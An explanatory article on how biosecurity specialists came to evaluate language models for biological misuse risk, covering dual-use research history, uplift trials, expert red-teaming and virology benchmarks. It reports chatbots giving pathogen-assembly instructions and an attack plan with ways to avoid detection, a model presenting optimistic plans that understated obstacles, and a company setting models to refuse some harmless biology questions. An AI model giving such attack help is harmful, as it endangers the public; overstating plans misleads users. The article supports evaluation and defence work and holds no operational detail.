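# How biosecurity expertise was brought into AI risk evaluation

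## What biosecurity specialists did before language models

Biosecurity is the work of preventing the deliberate misuse of biology and limiting the damage if it happens. Since early 2023, biosecurity specialists have helped AI developers and governments judge whether a language model could help someone cause biological harm. Language models, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and carry out tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model as an adversary might and judge how dangerous its answers are. In an uplift trial, experimenters give one group a model and compare its performance on a task with that of a control group, which has only the resources people would otherwise use, usually the internet. How much better the first group does is called uplift.

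The specialists came to AI from an older debate within biology about which experiments scientists should do and which results they should publish. Most of the research in question had a good purpose, but the same knowledge or tools could also serve harmful ends. Biologists call such research dual-use. Two episodes come up repeatedly in discussions of how to govern it.

### Mousepox and H5N1

In early 2001, Australian researchers looking for a contraceptive to control wild mice reported that they had unexpectedly made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, and some readers feared that the same change might let smallpox escape its vaccine. Harris points out in *Dual-Use Threats* that few people outside the field might have noticed if not for the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States that autumn.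 Until then, officials had mostly thought of biological threats as laboratory accidents or state weapons programmes. After the attacks they worried about terrorists too, and "biosecurity" became the name for keeping dangerous biology out of terrorists' hands.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, a biosafety committee at the researchers' institution examined the mousepox project's risks to people and the environment, and a government committee gave final approval. The researchers had raised the possibility of producing a virus lethal to the mice, but called it unlikely. How a hostile reader might use the result was a separate question, which became pressing only once the result existed. The team then consulted colleagues, the Australian government and the military, according to Parry (2002) in *Bioresearchers*.

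People never agreed on whether the team should have published. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the different positions. The Australian government leaned towards publication because another group might otherwise make the same mistake without seeing the danger. Critics replied that information on how someone might alter smallpox could only do harm. Other scientists at the team's institution thought the result was so predictable that the team should not have tried the experiment at all. Some experts were grateful because the published study showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox, and it prompted work on drugs.

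In 2003 a group of 32 journal editors agreed on voluntary guidelines for changing or rejecting papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit. Later that year the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, called for seven kinds of "experiments of concern" to be reviewed before they began. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) traces how these proposals led to a new advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board recommended extra scrutiny for a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern", because nearly all of biology is dual-use in the loose sense.

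The board's hardest case came in 2011. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*, and US officials asked the board for advice. It recommended that the journals publish both papers with certain details removed. Supporters of full publication said that health authorities needed the findings to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Opponents thought the details would make a malicious actor's task much easier, and many said that nobody should have done the work.

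The board had no legal power over the journals. In January 2012 the principal authors and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that the board met again in March to consider revised versions and reversed itself. It voted unanimously for full publication of one paper and by 12 to 6 for the other.

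By then redaction was unlikely to work well. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference, and a public quarrel over what to hide draws attention to it, a problem that Lewis and colleagues see in most late attempts at secrecy. US policy moved the decision earlier, to when scientists apply for funding. Under a March 2012 policy, funding agencies gave extra scrutiny to any proposal that involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and might produce one of seven worrying effects. Later rules followed the pattern of a 2013 framework for H5N1, which described the research that triggers review, listed the principles that the research must satisfy, and left the decision to officials above the agency that wants to fund it.

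After a run of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the government stopped funding some of this research while it reconsidered. It commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor whose staff later worked on several of the first studies of language models. In 2016 the board proposed dropping the list of pathogens and asking what the finished organism could do. Some researchers objected that nobody can know this before doing the experiment. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to complete a project to learn whether it should have gone ahead. The US health department adopted a version of the board's approach in December 2017.

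These review procedures flagged very little research. Rappert reports that of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after the 2003 guidelines, 3 went to additional biosecurity review. The publisher of *Nature* flagged 28 of 74,000 biological submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them over biosecurity concerns. The health department's 2017 framework led to four reviews in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institution did research of the kind it covered. Epstein suspects that either the respondents misread the definition or the policy missed most of the research it was meant to cover, and finds neither explanation reassuring.

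Current US rules are much stricter on paper. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review borderline proposals before agencies fund them. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country or institution that the government lists as a concern. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments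 in AI.

### Four ideas that carried over

Specialists took from this history some habits that shaped how they later tested AI. One is to map the threat pathway, the sequence of steps an attacker would have to complete, and use it to decide what to test. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical pathway that begins with a malicious intention, continues through laboratory work and ends with a release. Access to information matters mostly near the start.

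A hypothetical example shows why the whole chain of steps matters. Suppose an attack has three steps, with chances of success of 1 in 2, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. The chance of completing all three is 1 in 2,000. A model that made the first step certain to succeed would only double that chance, to 1 in 1,000. A model that made the last step as easy as the second would increase it tenfold, to 1 in 200. A test of the first step alone could therefore produce an impressive result but be a poor measure of the danger. Real attacks are more complicated because attackers can retry or look for another route, and nobody has good figures for the chance of success at each step.

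Specialists also ask what a person could do without the information. Lewis and colleagues treat a piece of information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm someone could do with what is already widely available. How much it adds depends on who receives it. A state with its own laboratories may rediscover a finding without help, while a lone amateur may be unable to use it even with full instructions. Specialists worry most about people between these extremes, who could use a missing piece of information but could not find it themselves. In AI policy, this comparison is called marginal risk, and uplift is the attempt to measure it.

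Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. Without it, a correct written answer may be of little use in the laboratory.

The last idea, the information hazard, is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Lewis and colleagues, who take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. The piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous to publish, and it may be skill in a technique rather than an experimental result. Warnings can also be hazardous, and Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that Al-Qaeda began its biological programme because of American concern about bioterrorism. An evaluator who announces that a model gives dangerous help on a particular point runs a similar risk.

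### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Long before language models, biosecurity specialists disagreed about how much protection tacit knowledge gives. Their answers still affect how they interpret results about AI.

Some specialists think the barrier is falling. Harris noted that by early 2016 laboratories could make modified organisms faster and more cheaply than before, with widely available equipment, and that some of this work took place at sites where amateurs had no institutional backing. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) accept that an attacker would need equipment, time and tacit knowledge, but argue that these obstacles are shrinking, partly because machines do a growing share of laboratory work and researchers can pay to use some of them remotely.

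Other specialists doubt that published methods and cheaper tools change very much. Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, treated the idea that new techniques are "de-skilling" biology as a myth. Grushkin and colleagues (2013) were similarly sceptical about what amateur biologists could do. Peppin and colleagues cite work by both groups when they call the remaining barriers formidable. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), emphasised organisation. In the weapons programmes she studied, skill belonged to teams as much as to individuals, and secrecy and poor management kept it from spreading. The Soviet programme had some 65,000 workers at its peak, according to Harris.

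The Soviet example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a state that wants an arsenal needs far more than a group that wants one attack. Head counts are also inconclusive. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They present the figure as a sign of a high barrier, but a reader who fears a single determined individual may think 30,000 is a lot. Lewis and colleagues took a middle position. Discussing one toxin, they judged that non-state groups would need considerable sophistication to turn it into a weapon, but that the difficulty was steadily falling.

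Both camps agree that skill matters, but they disagree about whether anything other than years of practice can supply it, such as a machine, a kit or a patient adviser who can explain what went wrong. A language model might serve as such an adviser, but only laboratory trials with inexperienced people could show how well it would do so.

### What AI evaluators already had

Machine-learning researchers had their own basic tool for finding out what a system can do, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which models are scored. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) published multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including virology, that anyone could download and run a model on. Some benchmarks come with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions, so that readers can tell whether 60% is good.

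Developers were also starting to publish system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards at release. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. OpenAI issued one of these reports with GPT-4 in March 2023. Capability thresholds came slightly later, when biosecurity specialists were already working on AI. These are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add protections or hold back a model. Anthropic adopted its first ones in September 2023. A test score that reaches a threshold gives the developer a reason to act, much as meeting the trigger in a research policy does.

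The two fields differ most in when they assess risk. Biologists try to judge an experiment before anyone does it, while AI developers usually train a model before assessing it because they cannot reliably predict its abilities. Some virologists objected to advance review on the grounds that nobody can know an experiment's result, and this objection is stronger for a model with thousands of possible uses. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues take a middle position, that developers should test models before deployment. Drawing on the disputes over pathogen lists, they also argue that evaluators should look for dangerous capabilities rather than familiarity with particular organisms. US policy on biological research is enforced through public funding, which has no counterpart in AI because private companies pay for the leading language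 models.

Biology and machine learning differ less in their approach to publication than they may seem to. Biology has a strong tradition of openness. Under a 1985 US presidential directive, the products of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the figures from the journals show that editors seldom made exceptions. Machine learning has also had cases of restraint. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, citing possible misuse.

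Machine-learning researchers distrust a score that nobody else can reproduce, so they publish a test's questions and often its code. Biosecurity specialists, however, may see a set of questions about the hardest steps in a biological attack as an information hazard, because readers can learn from it which steps experts consider hardest.

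## Expert red-teaming: how biosecurity specialists first tested AI models

Judging whether a model's free-form answer about biology would help an attacker takes more subject knowledge than counting its correct answers on a benchmark. It requires someone who knows what attackers usually lack. OpenAI and Anthropic both looked outside their own staff for such people.

### How the specialists arrived

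OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month it finished training the model. More than 50 took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and biological risk was one of 13 fields on the company's list. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed testers including a Kenyan lawyer, a writing teacher at a community college and a computational chemist. They worked with early versions of the model, including one with few safeguards, to see what it could do as well as what it would refuse.

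Testers researched questions about weapons with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the model could help people without scientific training find and understand hard-to-find public information, but that making a weapon takes more than information. Many of the model's answers were too vague to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes.

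This was an informal forerunner of the uplift trial. The testers picked the questions and did the searching on both sides of the comparison, and OpenAI did not say how many people or questions were involved. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried...*, noted that nobody had rigorously compared the model's speed with other methods. He interviewed one tester, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had spent about 10 hours with the model, mostly using a version without safeguards. "I didn't think it was that scary," she said. However, Kahn studies how AI affects the risk of war, and she asked about disinformation, hacking and military systems rather than biology.

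Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a specialist contractor that had analysed the risks and benefits of dangerous virus research for the US government. Gryphon began working with AI developers in February 2023. Its head, Rocco Casagrande, was a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector.

Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* recounts that in April 2023 a man carried a small black box into a building next to the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) identifies him as Casagrande and reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that might have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had packed the box. He had asked ChatGPT how to assemble such a pathogen, and its instructions, including what to buy, were accurate,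 according to Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (The New York Times, 2026).

The demonstration alarmed White House officials. It showed them that a chatbot could give accurate instructions and that an expert could obtain the materials. But Esvelt had worked on this danger for years and could recognise a correct answer, so the demonstration did not show how a novice would have interpreted the same conversation.

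Esvelt's group also tested novices. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in an MIT course. Three groups of three or four people with no technical background in the life sciences had an hour to see whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots seldom refused, and they named four candidate pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. The paper concludes that language models would put pandemic agents within reach of people with little or no laboratory training as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

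That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Soice and colleagues call the study a qualitative classroom exercise and say that they kept no detailed records. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, and they could use search engines on their own devices. Every group used chatbots, so it is unknown how much the students would have found without them. The chatbots also did not mention a requirement that makes one of the four pathogens much harder to obtain. The researchers knew enough to notice the omission, but a novice might not have. The exercise gave better evidence about safeguards, since it showed that those of mid-2023 seldom hindered people who had an hour to try. Soice and colleagues recommended, among other things, that outsiders skilled in assessing catastrophic biological risks test new models before release.

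Such testing soon became common. OpenAI and Gryphon designed questions for a later model, covering five stages from the first idea to release, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI also consulted specialists in bioweapons and bioterrorism when deciding which threats to plan for. Esvelt has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic. In comments to a US government agency, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan recommended red-teaming that evaluators could scale up while leaving testers room for creativity.

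Governments built up their own testing bodies. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) records that by March 2025 both the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute had tested the company's models before release. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the company's expert red-teaming separately from red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US institute's successor.

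### Gryphon's questions

Casagrande's *Written Statement* to a Senate forum in December 2023 gives the fullest public account of the early method. His team wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge, covering the whole threat pathway from choosing an agent to releasing it, so the answers could show which steps a model helped with.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so Gryphon asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could help with common problems in such work about as well as a postdoctoral scientist could.

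Casagrande thought that experienced scientists could get help with the parts of the pathway that no scientific education covers, and that beginners could get advice on which route would be easiest and what to do when a procedure failed.

Gryphon also tried to measure how fast the models were improving. Developers supplied versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, and the team asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. Repeating a question this often is useful because a weak model is rarely right. If it answers a question correctly once in 1,000 tries, a tester who asks ten times has a 99% chance of seeing only wrong answers. In 10,000 tries, the same model should give about ten correct answers, which is enough to compare it with a better model.

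The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred from this that a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that one a year later might find models that could truly aid misuse.

In a further project for Anthropic, Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. They discussed which kinds of misuse were most dangerous, what knowledge people still lacked to carry them out, and whether a future model might supply it. Their concerns went well beyond weapons aimed at people to include damage to ecosystems, disruption of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and models that could reconstruct details removed from sensitive papers. Removing details was the remedy that the US advisory board first proposed for the H5N1 papers in 2011, and such a model would defeat it. Anthropic wanted the list of misuses so that it could train its models not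 to help with them.

### From a right answer to a working plan

The finding that a model can answer a question "at least sometimes" is easy to misread as evidence that the model is reliable. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 30% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that ten answers in a row are all wrong is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a tester who asks ten times has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one right answer, and may be impressed. But if a plan has five steps that each depend on one such answer, someone who accepts the first answer at every step has a 0.3⁵ chance of getting all five right, or about 1 in 400.

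An expert gets far more out of this model than a novice does. If the expert asks ten times at each step and can always recognise the correct answer, the chance of getting through all five steps is (1 − 0.7¹⁰)⁵, or about 87%. A novice who asks ten times sees the same answers but has to pick one blindly, so the chance stays at 0.24%. Asking again helps the novice only if the right answers agree while the wrong ones vary, because the most frequent answer is then a good guess. If the model keeps making the same mistake, the most frequent answer may be wrong.

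A novice can also test an answer by trying it. If the novice can clearly tell whether each step worked, and gets a new answer for every attempt, each step takes an average of 3.3 attempts, or about 17 in all. If the novice can only tell whether the finished product works, the whole plan takes an average of more than 400 attempts. Real laboratory work falls between these two cases, and part of tacit knowledge is the ability to notice early that something has gone wrong.

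Real models don't fit this picture exactly, because they perform much worse on some steps than on others. But testers have observed the difference between the two kinds of user. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while those who didn't tended to carry the errors forward. The model gave optimistic plans that understated real obstacles, and it readily revised those plans once someone objected. Some of its figures were guesses. A user who cannot recognise the right answer may therefore end up with a plausible plan and too much confidence in it.

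### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published in July 2023, reported that the company had spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its model with leading biosecurity experts. Anthropic had hired Gryphon for the task, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). The experts and the company first settled which kinds of information would be dangerous, how an attacker would combine them, and how often a model would have to be accurate to pose a danger. The experts then questioned the model through a secure connection without the monitoring that applied to the public version.

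The specialists found that the model they tested sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level answers. Such answers were infrequent in most areas but not in all, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic judged that models without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone, and do some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It thought both effects were probably small but growing fairly fast. It warned that without safeguards the risks might materialise in two to three years rather than five or more. It also reported that filters and changes in training had reduced harmful answers.

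The forecast pointed to between July 2025 and July 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic still thought that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps of acquiring a biological weapon. By that judgement, Casagrande was too early in suggesting that truly dangerous models might exist in 2024. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems said he expected successors of its o3 model to reach the company's own high-risk level, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced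 threat actors".

This forecast looks about right about what models would be able to do, but it is hard to judge as a forecast of harm. The absence of a catastrophic biological attack doesn't settle the question, because the warning was about models without safeguards and developers have since added many. The assessment of capabilities is also cautious and comes largely from Anthropic, which made the forecast. Anthropic says that it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training, and that it treats the model as though it could.

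### What red-teaming leaves open

In his statement to the Senate forum, Casagrande acknowledged that red-teaming, his own method, could not by itself determine whether a model's knowledge was enough to help an attacker, or whether a search engine or even a library would have served as well. Answering that requires a comparison with a control group. Almost no such comparisons existed apart from a small trial with the research organisation RAND, and Casagrande called the lack of sufficiently large ones a major shortcoming.

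In November 2023 Semafor's reporter found too little evidence that language models increased the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with an ordinary search engine. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had stressed teamwork and organisation in her study of weapons programmes, told Semafor that each stage of such a project calls for different and highly trained experts. She argued that a model might one day replace some of their work, but not the practical wisdom people acquire in a laboratory. Casagrande said in the same article that the models were far more capable at science than he had expected, but he was talking about how much they could tell people, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that getting information was the hard part.

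Experts who test the same model can also reach different conclusions. Anthropic called its March 2025 results "mixed". Some experts saw improvement in the model's knowledge of certain aspects of turning a pathogen into a weapon. Others noted that its plans contained too many critical failures for an attack to succeed from start to finish. Both observations may well be correct, because one concerns the model's progress and the other the danger it posed at the time of the test. The developer then has to decide which matters more.

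The outcome also depends on the testers' skill with the model. Experts may need to learn how best to question it, which is one reason Anthropic recommends that subject specialists and language model specialists spend at least 100 hours on it together. A short test can reveal a danger, but if it finds nothing, the developer learns much less, because the testers may have missed something. Even if Kahn had spent her 10 hours with GPT-4 on biology, finding nothing dangerous would have provided little reassurance.

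Despite these weaknesses, red-teaming can find dangers that nobody thought to cover in a fixed set of questions. A clear example became public in 2026.

### The tests by Relman and Esvelt

David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025. His account appears in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a reprint of Dance's article. One evening the chatbot gave him a plan for an attack with a modified pathogen, including how to cause the most casualties and avoid being caught. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, which added some safeguards after his test that he considered insufficient.

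Esvelt and other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations with chatbots, including chatbots that anybody could use. Esvelt's were with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and he held back some that he thought were too dangerous to share. One scientist in the Midwest had received 8,000 words of instructions from a Google research tool. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

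Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all replied that Esvelt's conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its own biologists had found the information public and harmless, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. An OpenAI spokesperson said one of the examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do damage. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. She added that the company deliberately set its models to refuse some harmless biology questions as a precaution.

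The newspaper also showed the transcripts to seven outside experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus at all and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and reassembling it. He too worried about what experienced people might do with a model.

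The critics and the companies disagree mainly about what to compare the models' answers with. If the standard is whether each fact is already public, the companies have a good case. But The Star's article describes models that combined scattered facts into a plan and raised points the user had not asked about, which an ordinary search engine does not do. Measuring how much time or skill this saves an attacker would take an experiment, and neither side offered one. The transcripts are also a selection, so readers cannot tell how many conversations produced nothing useful, and outsiders cannot check Relman's test at all.

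Esvelt proposes that companies withhold a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. Developers have since gone some way towards this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. One is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical research organisations can apply for access to the other. OpenAI limits its model for biological research to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

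### Expert judgement in current system cards

Developers now ask experts for scores as well as impressions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. A 4 means it supplied insights that few experts in the world could provide. A second scale, from 0 to 3, measures the feasibility of the resulting plan.

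The biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2. Those who had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, rated the new one the same or lower. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic used this and other evidence to decide that the model had not crossed a capability threshold for novel weapons, which a model crosses only if it could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists.

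The scale improves on the 2023 testing because experts must now compare the model with a web search. But they make that comparison from memory, and no control group does the same work without the model. The panels are also small. When one of three chemists finds a model useless and the other two find it as good as a specialist, the reason isn't clear from the scores alone. The chemists may have asked about different things, or one may have been better at questioning the model.

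An expert's score for a model partly reflects how much the model helped someone with expertise. For the first time, Anthropic also asked some of its own science fellows to try to design a novel or enhanced agent. The model contributed a lot to the design, but the plans were only marginally feasible and had significant gaps in the procedures. The fellows found they needed their own knowledge of the subject to ask questions that produced useful answers.

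In the 2026 tests, reviewers thought Mythos 5.1 was very strong at choosing scenarios and at logistics, but it rarely produced new ideas. OpenAI got a similar result for GPT-6.2 Astra. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a pilot in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to draw new and dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended requests, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They reported that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. OpenAI withheld the details for safety.

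This conflicts with Relman's experience less than it seems to, because much of what disturbed him was operational planning, which he had not asked for. It also fits Casagrande's 2023 comments about scientists who get help outside their own training, and Kuhn's about the difficulty of turning a virus into a weapon. This evidence suggests that a model is most useful to a competent biologist who lacks the other skills an attack requires. This danger is narrower than the one in the MIT exercise, but it involves people who are much better able to act.

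Expert red-teaming still strongly influences the decisions that follow. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, observed that most of Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons depended on weaknesses that human testers had found, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of expert-level ideas. Testers will therefore have to notice if a later model overcomes those weaknesses. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, but wanted to know what score would have counted. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he is not convinced that tests of this kind would reveal the change in advance.

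## Tests of the model alone, scored against human experts

Expert panels take time to assemble, and their verdicts depend on who takes part. A benchmark needs experts mainly at the start, to write the questions and agree on the answers. Developers can then test many models on the same questions. It is hard, though, to write questions that test more than textbook knowledge.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

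SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, tried to compare models with human experts using the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains why the test concentrates on troubleshooting. Experiments often fail for no obvious reason, and a researcher must interpret an ambiguous result, often an image, before deciding what to try next. Much of the knowledge this requires is tacit, so a novice cannot easily look it up.

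SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of nearly six. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work, each describing an experiment and asking what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. People without the expertise then tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio discarded the questions they got right. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test leaves out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

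The web-search step applied the idea of marginal risk to each question by removing those a layperson could answer by searching online. A good score is therefore some evidence that a model can give help that a search engine does not readily provide.

SecureBio also wanted a demanding expert baseline, so it gave each of 36 virologists questions matched to the methods they said they knew best. They could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, but averaged only 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it outscored 94% of the virologists when compared with each on that person's own questions.

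This doesn't mean that o3 was a better virologist than 34 specialists. Each correct answer represents what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying that consensus. It thinks the models do well because they have learned from the whole field's writing. The test also doesn't let virologists ask colleagues or repeat an experiment, as they would in a real laboratory when stuck. SecureBio also noticed a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the answer key, and the key may be wrong in some of them.

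The result still surprised the people who built the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist, and Google had released it in February 2024, about a year before there was a test to show this. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* treats the delay as an argument for more rigorous testing before release. Working virologists had not noticed this ability either. When SecureBio asked some of its participants whether a model this good would make them more productive, almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using one.

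### What a score of 22% means

The scores are low largely because of how the test is marked. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. Five statements allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. The odds range from 1 in 16 with four statements to 1 in 1,024 with ten. A score of 22.1% is about seven times better than guessing on five-statement questions, though it would be worse than guessing on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, where a guess succeeds a quarter of the time.

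All-or-nothing marking also widens the gaps between test-takers' scores. If someone judges each of five statements correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is *p*⁵. The experts' score of 22.1% then corresponds to judging 74% of statements correctly, and the model's 43.8% to judging 85% correctly. The model's score is twice the experts', but it is only somewhat better at judging a single statement. These figures are rough because real questions vary in length and mistakes tend to cluster.

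Strict marking is justified because advice that is mostly right can still ruin an experiment, but it means that scores from different versions of a test are not comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a list of what such reports should disclose. Across those reports, SecureBio's virology questions appeared in two formats, one with a single correct option and one with several. For each evaluation, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partially met at most 5 of 19 criteria, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. Readers of those reports often could not tell exactly what a score measured.

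### Questions from the laboratory and from the threat pathway

Other benchmarks were based on ordinary research. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, contains multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and planning how to clone genes. Each question in its ProtocolQA section presents a common published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, describes the disappointing result and asks for the correction. Developers adopted LAB-Bench, although it is not specific to weapons, because an attacker would need the same general competence. In a 2025 comparison by Dev and colleagues at RAND, leading models outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks.

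OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by removing the answer options from 108 questions, so a model has to write the correction itself. A model given options can succeed by eliminating the implausible ones, which someone troubleshooting a failed experiment cannot do.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, began with the attacker instead. They object that existing benchmarks consist of disconnected questions, treat all attackers as equally capable and neglect the non-biological parts of an attack, and that most check whether an answer is right, not whether it improves on a conventional search. They also doubt the common precaution of replacing notorious pathogens with safer stand-ins, since a model may have learned quite different things about the two.

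Their framework divides the threat pathway for bacterial weapons into categories, elements, tasks and individual queries. From these queries they wrote 1,010 prompts, aiming for ones that conventional searches could not answer. In a pilot, 15 experts in microbiology, biological defence and covert operations graded 942 responses from one model. Each expert read between 200 and 400 responses, so each response had roughly three to six graders on average.

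The experts rated the responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public. They also estimated how likely an ordinary user was to accept each response instead of trying again or looking elsewhere. Few benchmarks measure this, although it matters a great deal for novices, who get little help from a correct answer if they distrust it and could waste months by believing a wrong one.

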